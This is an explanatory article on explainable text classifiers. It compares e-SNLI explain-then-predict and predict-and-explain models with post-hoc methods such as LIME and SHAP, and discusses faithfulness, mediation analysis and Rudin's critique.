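# Text classifiers with built-in explanations: how e-SNLI-style rationales and concept bottlenecks work, and where they fail

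## What it means for an explanation to come between the text and the label

Text classification assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a fact-checking tool marks a claim as supported or refuted by a document. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn the words into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers through many layers and produce a score for each label. The scores can be very accurate, but the numbers in between do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason, so such a model is usually called a black-box classifier.

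Researchers get explanations for a classifier's predictions in two ways. They can leave the classifier unchanged and use a separate method to explain each prediction afterwards, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build a glass-box classifier, which uses a readable step to get from the text to the label. This step, called a mediating explanation, can be a written sentence, a passage selected from the text, or a set of named factors. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether an explanation is really part of how the model reaches the label or only appears to be.

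### The man and the pickup truck

The standard test task is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 labeled pairs. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write a reason for each label.

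In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, and the annotator's explanation was that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

Leaning over a truck doesn't strictly entail touching it, since a man could lean over it with his hands behind his back. The label depends on a common-sense assumption that appears in neither sentence, and the explanation supplies it. This is why much of the work on NLI uses free-text rationales, which are newly written, and not only extractive ones, which are parts of the input. Highlighting "leans over" and "touching" would show a reader the right words but omit the step that connects them.

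### Four arrangements

Let x stand for the text (here both sentences), e for the explanation and y for the label. A classifier can connect them in four ways.

| Arrangement | Diagram | What y can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, explanation afterwards | x → y, then (x, y) → e | x |
| Explain-then-predict | x → e → y | e alone |
| Self-rationalising | x → (e, y), in one model | x, and e only if e comes first |
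| Text plus explanation | x → e, then (x, e) → y | x and e |

When the label comes first, the classifier takes in the truck pair and returns entailment. A second process then takes the pair and the word "entailment" and generates a sentence about leaning and touching. The label is already fixed, so deleting the sentence or reversing its meaning would not change it. The explanation e may also depend on the label y and on nothing else inside the classifier, since a fluent text generator given the word "entailment" can produce a defence of it whatever caused that output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets out standards of evidence for claims about models explaining themselves, distinguishes an explanation influenced by the cue that drove the answer from one influenced only by the answer. It proposes replacing the internal representation of the real cue with that of a different cue.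 If the explanation depends on the real cue, it should then shift towards the different one, and by more than it shifts after a matched disturbance that carries no information about any cue.

An explain-then-predict model generates the explanation first, then the label. One network, f, takes the truck pair and generates "leaning over a truck implies touching it". A separate network, g, takes only that sentence, without the premise or hypothesis, and returns entailment. If f had generated "a man can lean over a truck without touching it", g would presumably have returned neutral.

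A self-rationalising model produces both the label and the explanation itself. In the version that Camburu and colleagues built, the network encodes the two sentences as one list of numbers. A classifier turns that list into the label, and a text generator turns the same list, plus the predicted label as its opening word, into the explanation. For the truck pair, "entailment" and the sentence about leaning therefore come from the same encoding, but the label is not computed from the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large network could learn to imitate human explanations and to predict labels equally well without relying on shared information. Many newer models generate the label and explanation as a single string of text, so the order matters. If the label comes first, the explanation cannot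 affect it. If the explanation comes first, the model generates the label with both the pair and the explanation as input, which is the text-plus-explanation arrangement inside one network.

A generator network can write the explanation, and a separate classifier can then predict the label from the premise, the hypothesis and the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tested a variant in which the generator writes one explanation for each possible label (entailment, contradiction and neutral). The classifier scores each explanation alongside the text and chooses the label whose explanation scores highest. Chain-of-thought reasoning works similarly, in that a language model generates intermediate steps before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as sampling twice from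 one model, first the reasoning given the input x, then the answer given x and the reasoning.

Papers define "explain-then-predict" differently. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language, uses the term only where the label depends solely on the explanation, and classifies chain-of-thought as "predict-and-explain". In Sun's formula for explain-then-predict, the label can also depend on the input x. The name is best kept for the narrow sense, because the two versions differ in how a change to the explanation can affect the label.

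### When an explanation is a mediator

An explanation e mediates between the text x and the label y to the extent that the causal effect of x on y passes through e. We can define this effect by imagining that we overwrite e, change nothing else in the classifier, and observe what happens to y.

An explain-then-predict model's architecture places the explanation between the text and the label. The model computes an explanation e = f(x) from the text x, then a label y = g(e) from the explanation alone. Two texts that produce the same explanation must therefore receive the same label, and editing a text can change its label only by changing the explanation.

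If the label is instead computed as y = g(x, e), the text x can affect the label directly as well as through the explanation e. The network g may use the explanation heavily, slightly, or not at all. If g ignores it, the explanation is still readable but has no effect on the label. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because a classifier can reach high accuracy without the explanation when the text alone is enough to predict the label.

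Causal mediation analysis, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001, puts numbers on the two paths. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied it to chain-of-thought. Take an original text x₀ and an altered text x₁, with the explanations e₀ and e₁ that go with them, and write Y(x, e) for the outcome when the model receives text x and explanation e. Then:

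direct effect = E[ Y(x₀, e₀) − Y(x₁, e₀) ]

indirect effect = E[ Y(x₀, e₀) − Y(x₀, e₁) ]

where E is the average over many examples. For the truck, let x₁ be a pair in which the man walks past the vehicle, so that e₁ is "walking past a truck does not imply touching it". To measure the direct effect, give the model the walking premise but keep the explanation about leaning. To measure the indirect effect, keep the leaning premise and substitute the explanation about walking past. If the answer to this last combination is still entailment, the explanation was idle in this case. In an explain-then-predict model the direct effect is always zero, because Y(x₀, e₀) and Y(x₁, e₀) are both just g(e₀).

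Paul and colleagues scored Y as correct or incorrect, so their effects are drops in accuracy. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0, so almost all of the effect went through the written steps. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0 on the same problems, so altering the problem reduced accuracy more than altering the steps did. Both models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that the same diagram can describe both a model with nearly complete mediation and one with much weaker mediation.

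A mediating explanation can transmit the effect of something it doesn't mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the same split on prompts that contained a hint towards one answer, and measured how much of the hint's effect passed through written reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Something similar could happen in the truck example. Suppose the pair comes with a note saying that most people choose entailment, and the note leads the generator to produce the sentence about touching instead of the more cautious alternative. The note then affects the label through the explanation, but someone reading the explanation couldn't tell that there had been a note.

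### Faithfulness, plausibility and sufficiency

A person who relies on an explanation wants it not only to affect the label but also to be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most later work has adopted this distinction.

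A hypothetical classifier shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. It ignores the premise and returns entailment whenever the hypothesis has fewer than seven words. Given a premise about a man leaning over a truck and the six-word hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", it returns the right label. Most people would accept the explanation that leaning over a truck implies touching it, but that explanation is wholly unfaithful because the classifier ignored the premise. The explanation "the hypothesis has six words" is exactly faithful, but nobody would find it a convincing reason for entailment. If the premise changes to a man driving past the truck, the classifier will still return entailment, which is now wrong. Someone who read the faithful explanation could predict this mistake, while someone who believed the plausible one would expect a new label.

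The invented classifier is cruder than real ones but not absurd. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that received only the hypothesis still got 67% of SNLI labels right.

An explanation can seem convincing without being faithful, so asking people whether it is good cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but they would learn nothing true about how the system reached any answer.

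Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, even for explain-then-predict models. The structure of these models guarantees that the label is produced by way of the explanation, but not that the label predictor g uses the explanation as a person would. For example, g might return entailment for any explanation containing the word "implies", regardless of what the rest of it means. This is a form of label leakage, in which something other than the explanation's stated reason gives away the label. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't think faithfulness should be all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, and some input will always expose a gap between the two. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

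Sufficiency is a narrower property and easier to measure. An explanation is sufficient if it is enough on its own to predict the label. For extractive rationales, sufficiency is also a test of faithfulness, which involves running the classifier again on only the highlighted words and checking whether its prediction stays the same. For free text, one can train a classifier on explanations alone. Camburu and colleagues did this, and their classifier predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the SNLI test set.

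They also gave an example of an explanation that doesn't determine the label without the input. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park", but it also explains why the same premise contradicts "there is no person in the park". Such cases are rare in e-SNLI, perhaps because the workers were told to write explanations that would make sense by themselves, but they are common elsewhere. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared classifiers that received only the human-written explanation with classifiers that also received the input. Adding the input raised accuracy by about one point on e-SNLI, from 97.67% to 98.72%, and by 5.6 and 12.2 points on two versions of CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions.

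Those gaps show how strict mediation can reduce accuracy. If a designer closes the direct path from x to y, the explanation has to carry everything the label needs. Where it doesn't, accuracy falls, and the obvious repair is to let the classifier use the text again. But that restores the direct path, so the explanation may have no effect on the label.

### How much of the box is glass

People use "glass-box" for different degrees of openness, so the term alone does not establish which of these things a model achieves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) uses it for linear regression, decision trees and additive models, whose structure is itself a complete explanation. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) likewise applies it to systems whose coefficients an auditor can inspect, though it places the boundary with black-box systems on a spectrum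 of complexity. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, extends the term to a proposed hybrid in which a Bayesian network (an explicit map of variables and the probabilities that connect them) mediates the output of a generative model that is still opaque.

Explain-then-predict classifiers are glass-box only in this looser sense. In the pipeline that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, a person can read the sentence that passes between the two networks, but not the networks themselves, which have 220 million parameters each.

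Because f is opaque, it could hide a decision about the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues, following earlier critics, observe that it is odd to generate a reason before there is a label for it to support, and that f will therefore have to predict a label implicitly. The true diagram might then be x → y′ → e → y, where y′ is a preliminary label inside f. If f chooses y′ by the word-counting rule, a six-word hypothesis leads it to entailment, and it then generates a fluent sentence about leaning and touching. The second network takes in that sentence and returns entailment. The explanation is a mediator, since overwriting it would change the label, but the number of words in the hypothesis determined the label before f generated any of the explanation.

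## The case for explaining a black box after it has decided

An explain-then-predict model uses one network to write a readable explanation and another to predict the label from it, but both networks are still opaque. Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reasonably doubt that this is worth rebuilding a classifier for. They would train the most accurate classifier they can, then study it by changing the input text and recording how the output changes.

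Explaining a classifier's decisions afterward has large practical advantages. The classifier loses no accuracy, because it doesn't change. Nobody has to write explanations to train it, whereas e-SNLI required 6,325 crowd workers. The same method works on classifiers already in use, including commercial ones that customers can query but not inspect, and it lets a buyer compare two very different systems in the same way.

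Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that a network trained to explain itself may have the same biases that made people want an explanation, and that an external method may be less prone to them. When she wrote, most techniques for explaining deep networks were post-hoc.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the most popular methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is designed to work on any classifier. It relies on the idea that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on texts similar to the one being explained.

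To explain a prediction, LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present, and the list of weights is the explanation.

In this section, let f be the black-box classifier and g the linear model. For each copy z, f(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in question, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain. LIME looks for the g that minimises

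Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original text x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. For text, it is infinite if g uses more than K words, so the reader never sees more than K weights. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

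In this invented example, a spam filter gives the email "Free lunch Friday" a spam probability of 0.70. Only seven versions of this email keep at least one word, so we can list them all instead of sampling.

| Words kept | Spam probability f(z) | Weight in the fit π(z) |
|---|---|---|
| free lunch Friday | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| free lunch | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| free Friday | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| lunch Friday | 0.10 | 0.7 |
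| free | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| lunch | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Weighted least squares gives a base value of 0.21, plus 0.62 for "free", minus 0.04 for "lunch" and minus 0.09 for "Friday". This linear model is within 0.03 of the filter's output on all seven versions. From it, the filter's owner can see that "free" is almost the only reason an ordinary invitation went to the spam folder. LIME needs thousands of copies for real texts, but Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

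### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the additive form but took the weights from game theory. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), splits a prediction into a base value and one contribution for each of the M words:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

A word's contribution is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive explanation with three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, an absent word gets zero, and if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, that word's contribution never falls. LIME can violate the first and third properties because its designers chose the weights π(z) by judgment. Kernel SHAP, the version that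 works on any classifier, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but uses weights derived from the proof.

A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words, so in practice SHAP also has to sample. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow and LIME as giving up some precision for efficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof also leaves someone to decide what value the model takes when a word is missing. In an example from *The Explanation Game* (2019), a sentiment classifier's base value is its output on an empty string. Replacing missing words with a placeholder, or with words from other texts, could produce different contributions for the same prediction.

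### The newsgroup classifier

The best argument for post-hoc explanation is a case where it exposed a fault that accuracy figures had hidden. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME then showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

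To see how much this mattered, the team collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier scored only 57.3% on them, where guessing would get half right. A second version, trained after the team removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test, lower than the first version. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after reading explanations of both classifiers' predictions on six posts.

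Other workers then repaired the bad classifier by marking words they thought it should not use. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each repaired classifier took just under 11 minutes in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers didn't know those pages existed. The repair required no annotated explanations or new architecture.

The newsgroup classifier was an easy case for LIME. It took individual words as input and its fault lay in individual words, so LIME's linear model could express exactly what had gone wrong. A linear model would have been less suitable for a classifier whose fault lay in how it combined words.

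### Approximations that miss

An additive explanation can be misleading even for a two-word review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. SHAP assigns +0.3 to "not" and 0 to "bad", which, added to the 0.5 for an empty text, correctly give 0.8. "Bad" gets 0 because it lowers the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone and raises it by 0.4 after "not", and SHAP averages the two effects. A reader who saw only the SHAP values would conclude that "bad" made no difference.

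Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text in question. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. That would help, although how much a good fit tells users depends on the copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting procedure. A list of weights alone shows neither the quality of the fit nor these uncertainties.

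The copies are also a problem because they can be unlike the sentences the classifier learned from. Deleting "leans" from the truck premise, for example, leaves "A man in an orange vest over a pickup truck". The classifier's output on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles whole sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes probing models with fluent altered texts instead.

### Methods that disagree

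Post-hoc methods often disagree, which they would not do if they were all close approximations to the same thing. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to a classifier that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both rankings.

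This is a strict measure, because two methods can select the same words in a different order. When order was ignored, agreement reached 61% for one pair of closely related methods. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network, so the exact figures don't carry over to current models. The survey of users is harder to discount. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

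Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right. Camburu showed in her thesis that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation in terms of its input, and that two common families of methods produce different ones. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for the classifier to return "negative". Leave-one-out, which deletes a single word at a time, gives both words a score of zero because the classifier still returns "negative" when only one is deleted. SHAP splits the credit equally between them. Both results are accurate, because leave-one-out measures what would happen without a word, while SHAP measures the word's average contribution. A user who doesn't know which one a method measures can draw the wrong conclusion.

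One response is to train the classifier so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. The developer can then adjust how much the methods disagree. But the main attraction of post-hoc explanation is that it doesn't require changing the classifier, and this approach does. Nor does it establish that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

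### A woman is a person

For NLI, even perfectly accurate word weights would also fail to show how the classifier relates the words to each other. Camburu and colleagues imagine a method that extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" as the reason for a label. The list doesn't show whether the classifier learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors" at all. The direction matters because "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but not the other way around.

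Scores for pairs of words could show that "woman" and "person" matter jointly, but not which implies the other. Testing the classifier directly is better than relying on weights. If someone swaps the premise and the hypothesis and the label stays at entailment, the classifier has not learned the direction of the implication. This post-hoc test provides good evidence, but someone has to think of the relation before they can test it. A written explanation would state the relation without anyone having to think of it first, though the classifier may not have used it.

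### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanation for decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

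Even an explanation model that matches every output of a black box may rely on different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a model that uses race could closely imitate one that never does. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

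Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences performed about as well. She suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's case on accuracy is much weaker for text. Her main evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, and a sentence has no such columns until somebody builds them. Her 90% argument also has less force for an engineer looking for a recurring fault across dozens of explanations than for a defendant who needs to know the reason for one decision. She grants that post-hoc explanations can expose serious faults. One neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, where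 it indicated the type of equipment. This fault is much like relying on "Posting", and she says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed it.

Rudin assumes that interpretable models supply explanations faithful to what they compute. This is true of a model made of three if-then rules, because the rules are the whole model. The assumption still needs testing for neural networks, as Jacovi and Goldberg reply in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, a set of weights that controls how much a network draws on each word. Some researchers regarded these weights as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Explain-then-predict models pass a sentence between two large networks, and that sentence has more in common with attention than with a list of three rules, so Rudin's argument doesn't automatically favour these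 models over LIME.

### Tests on recent language models

Two common tests of word scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, work by deleting words. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses both. To test comprehensiveness, which is whether the scores have picked out all the words that matter, researchers remove the high-scoring words and measure how far the prediction moves. Both tests share LIME's weakness of running the classifier on broken text.

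A stricter test checks whether an explanation recovers a rule that the researcher already knows. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text, and planted known rules in 86 test cases. Some of the rules had two triggers, either of which was enough. On these, ordinary Kernel SHAP, which was run on probabilities p, recovered the interaction between the triggers 57.1% to 82.1% of the time. Running it on log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), raised this to between 89.3% and 100%. Log-odds help because they have no upper limit, whereas once the first trigger has pushed the probability close to 1, the second can hardly raise it further. For rules that required both triggers, the two scales performed about equally well.

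These results are encouraging, but they come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and a planted trigger is far simpler than judging whether leaning over a truck implies touching it. They also show that an explanation can depend heavily on a setting its reader never sees. The method was fast enough, taking 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input for 512 altered copies. Models that generate their answers as text are much slower to explain this way, because each altered copy can require generating a new answer.

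The remaining advantage of post-hoc explanation, that it preserves the most accurate model, is now also in dispute. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts before its output. They report that it scored, on average, within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power on general benchmarks. In their smaller experiments, the performance penalty from adding the concepts stayed small and fixed as computing power grew. The team works for Guide Labs, which developed the model. General benchmarks are also only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

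Steerling-8B also learned from texts with masked words, so a text with a missing word is a normal input for it. The owner of an existing classifier might well have to retrain it to get the same benefit.

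## The case for writing the explanation first: e-SNLI

A classifier can return the right label for a bad reason, and its test accuracy won't reveal the problem. LIME exposed this in the newsgroup classifier, but only after training, and only because the fault lay in individual words. Camburu and colleagues wanted to build a safeguard into the classifier itself. They argued that if a model first generates a reason and then computes the label from that reason alone, a correct label is more likely to have been reached for a good reason.

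e-SNLI argues, in part, that shortcuts are less useful for generating explanations than for predicting labels. In SNLI, a hypothesis containing "nobody" or "sleeping" usually contradicts its premise, so a network can learn to guess the label from that word. The word helps much less in generating an explanation of the contradiction. When trained on hypotheses without premises, the label network got 66 of 100 test items right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100.

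Camburu notes in her thesis that when a model predicts the label first, its explanation generator has no access to the label classifier's inner workings, so the explanations may not be faithful. She expected writing the explanation first to make faithful explanations more likely, but she didn't claim it would guarantee them.

In 2018 there was little data for training such a model. One existing collection, for elementary science questions, had only 1,680 explanations. Camburu and her co-authors added explanations to all of SNLI. They chose ordinary sentences over formal logic because workers can write them without training and any user can read them.

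### Collecting the explanations

The 6,325 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and explained why the label was correct. The explanations therefore justify a known answer rather than record how a person reached it.

Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. For entailment pairs, they had to highlight something in the premise, and for contradiction pairs, something in both sentences. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Workers often mistakenly pointed to details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, but a pair is neutral because the hypothesis adds something that the premise doesn't support. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind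 a laughing child on a swing, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter. The worker's explanation was "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

Software in the worker's browser rejected any explanation that was shorter than three words or copied either sentence. It also required some words that the worker had not highlighted, since an explanation has to connect the highlighted words. The instructions asked for sentences that would make sense on their own. For example, Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". An explain-then-predict model needs self-contained explanations because its second network receives only the explanation.

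e-SNLI contains one explanation for each of about 549,000 training pairs and three for each of the roughly 20,000 validation and test pairs. Workers wrote 86 explanations on average, with a standard deviation of 403, so a small minority of them must have written a large share of the dataset.

A worker could pass all the automatic checks by joining the two sentences with a stock phrase, as in "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" or "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Such explanations contain no reason. The team drew up a list of templates, 56 according to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets. They then searched the whole dataset for explanations fewer than ten character edits from a template. The search caught 11% of them, which the team had annotated again.

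This filter catches only explanations that repeat the original sentences almost in full. The explanation for the truck pair, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", has the same form as the entailment template, but it passes because it omits the orange vest and rewords the hypothesis. The filter also missed some fuller copies. *NILE* (2020), which describes a later model, excluded every training pair whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, which removed roughly 3% of the pairs and left about 532,000.

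To measure the explanations' quality, the team graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand. They scored each one from 0 to 1, so an explanation that made one of two required points got a half. The total error rate was 9.62%, but it varied by label: 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments.

Entailment was harder to explain partly because an explanation had to cover everything in the hypothesis that was not already in the premise, whereas one good point was enough for the other labels. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often made only one point. In many other entailment pairs, the hypothesis was little more than a shortened premise, and workers just restated it. Camburu later granted that this was not strictly a mistake, since those pairs had nothing notable to explain.

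The published error rates don't quite agree. SNLI has about equal numbers of each label, so the overall rate should be close to the plain average of the three label rates, which is 12.06%, but the reported total is 9.62%. The sample would need to contain unusually few entailment pairs to produce that total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It is safer to assume that roughly one explanation in eight to ten is faulty.

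### Predict-and-explain

Both of the team's designs start from InferSent, an existing network for turning sentences into lists of numbers. It uses LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time, here in both directions. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers for each sentence, u for the premise and v for the hypothesis. InferSent then combines them into one longer list:

s = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

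The term |u − v| is the size of the difference at each position, and u ⊙ v is the product at each position. Both help the rest of the network compare the two sentences.

In the predict-and-explain model, the label classifier and the explanation generator, a second LSTM, both take s as input. The generator's first word is the correct label during training and the classifier's predicted label after training.

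The model learns both tasks together by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

L_label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. L_explanation is the sum of the same quantity over every word of the human explanation, which makes it much larger. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the generator gives each word of a 12-word explanation a probability of 0.1. The label loss is then 0.22 and the explanation loss is 27.6. With α = 0.6, the label contributes 0.13 to the total and the explanation contributes 11.1, so the explanation supplies most of the loss even though the label has the larger weight.

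Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. They chose the size of the generator in the same way. They didn't consider the quality of the explanations in either choice, because they wanted to find out whether a classifier could also provide explanations without becoming less accurate. The model scored 83.96% on the test set, almost the same as the 84.01% that InferSent scored without explanations.

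### Explain-then-predict

The explain-then-predict model consists of two separately trained networks. The explanation network is the predict-and-explain model without its classifier, and its generator no longer receives a label as its first word. The label network is trained on human explanations but receives generated ones when the pipeline runs.

There were two versions of the explanation network. In the plain version, everything the generator receives about the two sentences is in the fixed list s. The other version adds attention, which lets the generator draw on individual words. Before generating each word of the explanation, it gives word t of the premise a weight

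w_t = exp(q · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

where the network computes q from the generator's current state and k_t from word t, and the sum runs over all the words of the premise. The weights add up to 1. The generator then receives a weighted average of the word representations, and a separate module does the same for the hypothesis. With the truck pair, for instance, the network could give "leans" a high weight just before generating "touching".

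Here the team chose the generator's size by how well it predicted the wording of human explanations in the validation set, without considering label accuracy.

### What the two designs achieved

| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Explanations correct (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01 | – | – |
| Predict-and-explain | 83.96 | 34.68 | 22.40 |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.59 | 49.80 | 24.14 |
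| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 | 27.58 |

Explaining first lowered label accuracy by a little over two points, and the share of correct explanations nearly doubled when the model also used attention. The label accuracies are averages over five training runs. To measure the share of correct explanations, the team took one run of each model and graded its explanations for the first 100 test items by hand.

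For predict-and-explain, e-SNLI counts only the 80 items with the right label, because a model that has to defend a wrong label can't be expected to produce a correct explanation. For the explain-then-predict models, the paper describes grading all 100 explanations, while Camburu's thesis limits the score to items with the right label. If the paper's description is accurate, the table understates the advantage of explaining first, because the explain-then-predict scores include items with wrong labels.

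A gap of 30 points is unlikely to be an accident of a small sample, but the models differed in more than the order of explanation and label. The best explain-then-predict model had attention, which accounts for about half of the gap, and predict-and-explain did not. The team also selected predict-and-explain for its labels and explain-then-predict for its explanations. A fairer comparison would have included a predict-and-explain model with attention, selected for the quality of its explanations. Without it, the experiment shows that this pipeline generated better explanations, but not how much of the improvement came from explaining first.

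Correct labels also did not always come with correct explanations. If the attention model's label accuracy on the 100 graded items was close to its overall 82%, at least a fifth of its correct labels came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, whichever way the team counted.

In one test item, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The attention model generated the explanation that nobody can look "at a medical and a book at the same time". This is nonsense, but the model's label network still returned the correct label, contradiction. Predict-and-explain also returned contradiction, with the explanation "A man is not a woman", which got full marks.

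In this example, the explain-then-predict explanation is more useful for judging the label, even though it is nonsense. It was the only input to the label network, so a reader who sees it has good grounds to distrust the label. In predict-and-explain, "A man is not a woman" had no effect on the label, and the classifier may have chosen contradiction for some unrelated reason. The quality of that model's explanations is therefore weak grounds for trusting or doubting its labels. This is the best argument for explaining first, and it holds whichever design generates more correct explanations.

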